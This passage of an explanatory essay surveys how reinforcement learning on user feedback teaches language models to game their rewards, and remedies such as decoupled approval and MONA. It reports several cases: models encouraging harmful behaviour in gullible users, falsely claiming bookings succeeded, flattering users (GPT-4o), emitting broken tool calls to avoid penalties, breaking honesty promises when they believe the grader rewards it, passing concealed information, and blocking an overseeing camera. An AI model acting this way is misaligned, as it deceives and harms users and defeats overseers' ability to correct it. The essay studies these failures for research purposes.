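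Most real people would not reward a therapist for encouraging drug use. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into "gameable" users, who gave good feedback for harmful encouragement, and others, who did not. Each conversation began with background hinting that the user was gullible or dependent on the chatbot, if gameable, or independent, if not. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The same happened when the backgrounds distinguished the groups by something other than gullibility.

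An example shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose 2% of users are gameable, and they approve of encouragement 90% of the time and of sober advice 30% of the time. Other users approve of encouragement 20% of the time and of sober advice 70% of the time. An assistant that treats everyone alike does best with sober advice, which earns 69.2% approval. One that encourages only the gameable users earns 70.4%. The gain is only 1.2 points, so a developer who watches average approval would see almost no change. But the training gradient from a gameable user's conversation is as large as it would be if everyone were gameable. The behaviour takes longer to learn only because these conversations are rarer.

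The experiment has no real users, and Williams and colleagues concede that the feedback in some settings is unrealistic, particularly feedback from users who try something harmful and enjoy it. The experiment shows what training does if some users give such feedback, but it doesn't measure how many would. Paid raters may be harder to exploit in this way, because the model usually knows nothing about the individual rater and can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

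### Safeguards that did not work

Williams and colleagues mixed examples of safe behaviour from two public datasets into every round of training as a precaution, but this did little to reduce the harm, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the total.

They also had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and veto harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction to look for harm, a written list of principles, a five-point harmfulness scale, and a version that used the vetoed replies as bad examples instead of discarding them. Vetoes often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, vetoes stopped the model from learning to claim falsely that bookings had succeeded, but it learned instead to steer users away from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at the destination. This steering is harder to detect and, unlike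 a false booking, may never be discovered.

In the therapy and political settings, the vetoes removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. A veto is itself a cutoff that removes the replies on one side, and training can still favour whichever replies on the other side get the best ratings.

Standard tests did not reveal the problem either. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on two tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and one of toxic language. When 2% of users in the therapy setting were gameable, the trained model's scores did not differ from the original's. Models trained with the extra safety data scored better on these tests even though they still behaved harmfully in the therapy conversations. Testers can find such behaviour only if they include the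 kinds of user who set it off.

### The thumbs-up in GPT-4o's reward

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o that it had trained partly on a new reward signal, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI says its reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. Their relative weights shape how the model behaves.

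User ratings were a reasonable signal on their own, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they sometimes favour agreeable replies. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that the update's changes had each looked beneficial individually but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in how much user ratings count toward the reward can switch training from strengthening frankness to strengthening flattery. Suppose the main signal scores a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users rate the frank reply 0.5 on average and the flattering one 0.9. If user ratings make up 30% of the reward and the main signal makes up the rest, the frank reply gets a reward of 0.71 and the flattering one 0.69, so training strengthens frankness. At 40%, with the same replies and users, the rewards are 0.68 and 0.72, so training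 strengthens flattery.

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its required pre-release checks did not include a test for it. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give long-term satisfaction more weight. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period should catch flattery that people soon tire of. But it would also reward a model for making people more attached to it, if attached users report more satisfaction.

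This is weaker evidence about user ratings than the simulations provide, because the update changed several things at once and the diagnosis comes from the company itself. But it does show that the incentive exists outside simulations and that a widely used model changed in the expected direction.

### Code suggestions that people accept or reject

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has published unusually detailed accounts of training on users' decisions. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and may display a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company trains the model on which suggestions programmers accept.

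Too many wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model must also learn when to show nothing. An earlier product, GitHub Copilot, apparently handled this with a separate filter that calculated a score from 11 features and hid any suggestion scoring below 15%. Cursor wanted the Tab model itself to stop producing poor suggestions. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

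0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only if p is above 25%. A policy gradient can therefore teach the model to apply a 25% cutoff without anyone writing the cutoff into the program or differentiating through it.

The actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size, as it should. The simple formula, which ignores size, would give 0.70 to a trivial completion that people accept 95% of the time, but only 0.25 to a long, useful one that they accept half the time.

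The method needs fresh data because the policy gradient is correct only for suggestions drawn from the model it is updating. Cursor therefore releases a new version, collects users' decisions and trains again every 1.5 to 2 hours. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before and rejected far fewer. This is an improvement as long as the accepted suggestions were about as useful as the old ones.

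Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks in conversation with the user. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a new version every five hours. In an A/B test, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and follow-up messages expressing dissatisfaction fell by 3.13%.

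Cursor also discloses two cases in which the model learned behaviour that got around the reward. Composer uses tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor at first discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. The model began to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. This could happen without the model planning it, because each failure with a valid call made that behaviour less likely, while broken calls carried no penalty and so could become more common. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as bad examples.

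In the other case, part of the reward depended on the model's edits, so the model could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. A question is often the right response to an unclear request, but this reward never penalized asking too many. The share of replies containing edits fell steeply until the company noticed and changed the reward.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that a model has a harder time getting away with cheating when it serves real users, who have work to finish and will complain, so each attempt works like a bug report. This is plausible for code that fails to run, but less reassuring where users can't see what went wrong, like the simulated customers whose booking had failed, or where they like the result, as many of GPT-4o's users did. Even at Cursor, it was monitoring of the model's behaviour that revealed it was asking too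 many questions.

### A habit that scored well, or pursuit of the score

Composer appears to dodge a penalty, and the training record fits two different explanations. The model may have acquired a habit of asking questions when a task looks hard, or it may represent how its work is scored and choose whatever it expects to score well. Both would produce the same behaviour until the scoring changes.

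Alex Turner argued in the 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* that we should not assume a model trained on reward comes to want reward. The reward is a number in the training program that determines how strongly an update reinforces the computations behind an action. The model need never observe or represent it. In the laptop shop, a purchase that follows the pushy reply raises s, and afterwards the assistant mentions the sale more often. The assistant can change in this way without wanting purchases or knowing that anyone counts them.

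Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, quotes a definition of a cognitive pattern as a computation inside the AI that influences its actions, such as a routine that grabs trash whenever it appears in the middle of the camera's view. Training makes such patterns more or less influential. A robot rewarded for collecting trash may end up with this routine and no interest in reward.

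Some trained systems have learned the narrower habit. One program earned a reward for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of a game level and learned to run to the right whether or not the coin was there.

The main reply to Turner's argument is that if a model ever develops a pattern of aiming at reward, training reinforces that pattern too, because working out what the grader checks and doing it scores well on many tasks. Turner's argument shows only that training on reward need not produce reward-seeking. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether a particular model seeks reward.

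### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on models from OpenAI. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. On this definition, the question is what the model would do if it held different beliefs. They tested that as follows:

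1. Write two sets of artificial documents. In one, the automatic grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed.
2. Train one copy of the model on each set, so that the two copies come to hold opposite beliefs.
3. Give both copies the same task and compare what they do.

A model with a fixed habit should behave the same way in both copies. One that follows the grader should change its behaviour to match the grader's supposed preference, and one that follows the leadership should change in the opposite direction. Højmark and colleagues put the claims in training documents rather than in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve an odd claim in a prompt or recognise it as a test.

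They applied the method to checkpoints, or saved copies, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that aimed at capability and included no safety training. In one coding task, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest and could finish the task only by breaking the promise. The table gives the share of runs in which it did so:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
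|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it saw any documents, the later checkpoint already broke its promise about as often as the 87% in the table. The fall to 9% indicates that much of this behaviour depended on what the model believed about the grader, though someone who saw only the behaviour might have called it a habit of finishing tasks no matter what. Both sets of documents discuss honesty, which probably made the models more honest overall, so the difference between the copies is more informative than either rate alone.

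Across 14 coding evaluations of style choices, such as which quotation marks to use, the models also sided with the grader more often as the run progressed. Their tendency to take sides changed comparatively little when neither competing party was a grader, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints had merely become better at absorbing documents. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

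The checkpoints had no safety training, so the results do not describe the o3 that people used. The trend also varied between evaluations. The definition does not distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, but it does distinguish both from mere habit, at least on these tasks.

The model's written reasoning is less reliable evidence. Højmark and colleagues found that the two o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts on targeted tests but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, models that reasoned before replying almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, although their training had not included written reasoning. Such reasoning could come from a habit that the model rationalizes or from a deliberate strategy.

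Whether a model has learned a habit or pursues its score matters most for effects that training never sampled. The pushy shop assistant has learned one sentence that sells laptops. If the shop begins to reward subscriptions, a model that has only learned the habit will keep producing that sentence, while a model that pursues the score will look for ways to sell subscriptions. Similarly, a forecaster that had learned from other tasks to pursue its score could work out that reporting above 0.6 would make the official fund the project, even though the gradient at 0.5 is zero and it had never tried such a report. Such a model would be able to find incentives that are hidden from the training algorithm on a given task.

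### Why some traits spread during training

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a trait that does nothing to earn the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how the average of a trait changes under selection. In its simplest form, when training raises or lowers each reply's probability in proportion to how far its reward is above or below average, the equation is

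change in the average trait = learning rate × covariance of trait and reward

Suppose half of a model's replies are correct and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The reward doesn't depend on tone, but 80% of the correct replies happen to open with a compliment, compared with 40% of the wrong ones. The covariance between reward and compliments is 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the share of replies with compliments rises from 60% to 61% in one step. As the wrong replies disappear, the covariance approaches zero and the share levels off near 80%.

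The paper's toy model works this way. Its reward depends only on the hidden quality of an action, yet a trait becomes more common if it correlates positively with quality and rarer if it correlates negatively. A trait that no available action has cannot spread, whatever its correlation with reward.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues develop a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that developers can address the cause of a bad trait rather than its symptoms. The researchers tested it on several models and training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking.

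If 10,000 training episodes all cover one task, a habit suited to that task gets all the reinforcement it needs. If they are spread evenly over 100 tasks, each task-specific habit has only 100 episodes in which to develop, while a strategy of working out what the grader wants can gain from all 10,000. The forum post *Physics of RL* reached a similar hypothesis with a toy model. In that model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end of training if the tasks are varied enough, and the variety needed follows a power law in the starting probability of reward-seeking.

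Training on varied tasks favours any general strategy, not only reward-seeking. Arithmetic also transfers across many tasks, as commenters on the post point out, and so do the abstract reasoning skills that developers want. The outcome depends on how easily the model can learn each general strategy and how much that strategy adds to the score once the model has the useful skills.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that a model might aim at several things other than reward and still do as well as possible in training. The post considers it far from certain that any such motivation will arise, partly because developers can change which motivations do well. One technique, inoculation prompting, tells the model during training that the rewarded behaviour is acceptable in that setting, so a model that means to follow instructions can do so without losing reward. Højmark and colleagues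 regard this as a partial remedy. They are also doubtful about simply adding more varied examples, the standard fix for unwanted behaviour, because a model that correctly guesses what each grader wants will score well on those too.

### Taking influence back out of the gradient

A policy gradient picks up a reply's influence on the person who scores it, so some researchers have looked for ways to remove that part of the gradient. A stop-gradient doesn't help, because the calculation never contained a derivative of the person's response. Removing that part requires changing which results count towards which actions.

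Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proposed one such change in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. For each situation, the model draws two actions independently. It carries out one of them, a, and asks for a rating of the other, b. Training then adjusts the probability of b only. If carrying out a shifts the rating by an amount c(a), the average gradient is

average of [A(b) + c(a)] × (d log π(b)/ds) = average of A(b) × (d log π(b)/ds)

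where A(b) is the honest rating and π(b) is the probability of b. The term with c(a) drops out because a and b are independent and the last factor averages to zero, which is also why a baseline does not bias the estimate.

Suppose users in a neutral mood rate a frank reply 0.5 and a pushy one 0.3, but receiving the pushy reply excites them, which adds 0.4 to any rating they then give. With ordinary feedback, the pushy reply is rated 0.7 and the frank one 0.5, so training strengthens pushiness. With decoupled feedback, the excitement raises both replies' ratings equally, so the frank reply stays 0.2 ahead and training strengthens frankness.

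Uesato and colleagues proved that decoupled approval removes the incentive to tamper for a natural class of feedback distortions. They also tested it in a simulated 3D world where the feedback passed through objects that the agent could move. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning interfered with the feedback, while those trained with decoupled approval learned the intended task.

This independence is not enough if influence changes opinions about one particular reply. Suppose the pushy reply persuades people that urgency is helpful, which adds 0.4 to ratings of pushy replies only. Their average rating is then 0.3 + 0.4p, which exceeds 0.5 when p is above one half. Training would still move a model that starts at p = 0.1 towards frankness, but it would make a model that is already mostly pushy even pushier.

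With this method, developers also can't use purchases or accepted suggestions as the training signal, because users can't act on a reply that was never sent. Instead, a person has to judge whether the reply would have been good.

*MONA* (2025), by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, addresses influence that takes several steps to produce reward. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it. MONA credits it only with the reward at its own step and an overseer's rating of how useful the action looks for the future. The foresight comes from the overseer, so training cannot reinforce an action for what it later led to.

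One experiment in the MONA paper had a language model write tests for a program and then write the program. Suppose programs pass trivial tests 95% of the time and thorough ones 60% of the time. If the first step is also rewarded when the program passes, training makes the model more likely to write trivial tests. Under MONA, the first step's reward depends on an overseer, who might rate thorough tests 0.8 and trivial ones 0.3, so training makes the model more likely to write thorough tests. The second step is still rewarded if the program passes.

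Farquhar and colleagues found that ordinary training led the model to write tests that were easy to pass, and that MONA avoided this. In a second experiment, on loan applications, ordinary training led the model to pass concealed information from one step to the next. In a third, an agent in a simple grid world learned to block the camera that watched it. MONA prevented both without the overseer having to recognise either trick.

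The drawback is that the model can't discover a good long plan unless the overseer sees the value of each step beforehand. A move that looks pointless to the overseer gets no credit, even if it helps ten steps later. With a short-sighted overseer, the trained model may therefore be less capable than one that learns from results. Commercial pressure favors learning from results, since the Composer team expects its model to work alone for hours and to learn from users' verdicts on the finished work.

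MONA also doesn't prevent a model from learning a trick that is rewarded immediately. In the therapy conversations of Williams and colleagues, the model sent a single reply and the user rated it right away, so there was no later reward to remove. The lie about a successful booking also got good feedback immediately. MONA would help in such cases only if the approval came from someone other than the user the reply had won over. If a developer then chose among the trained versions by how many users came back, this outer loop would again let influence over users affect the outcome.
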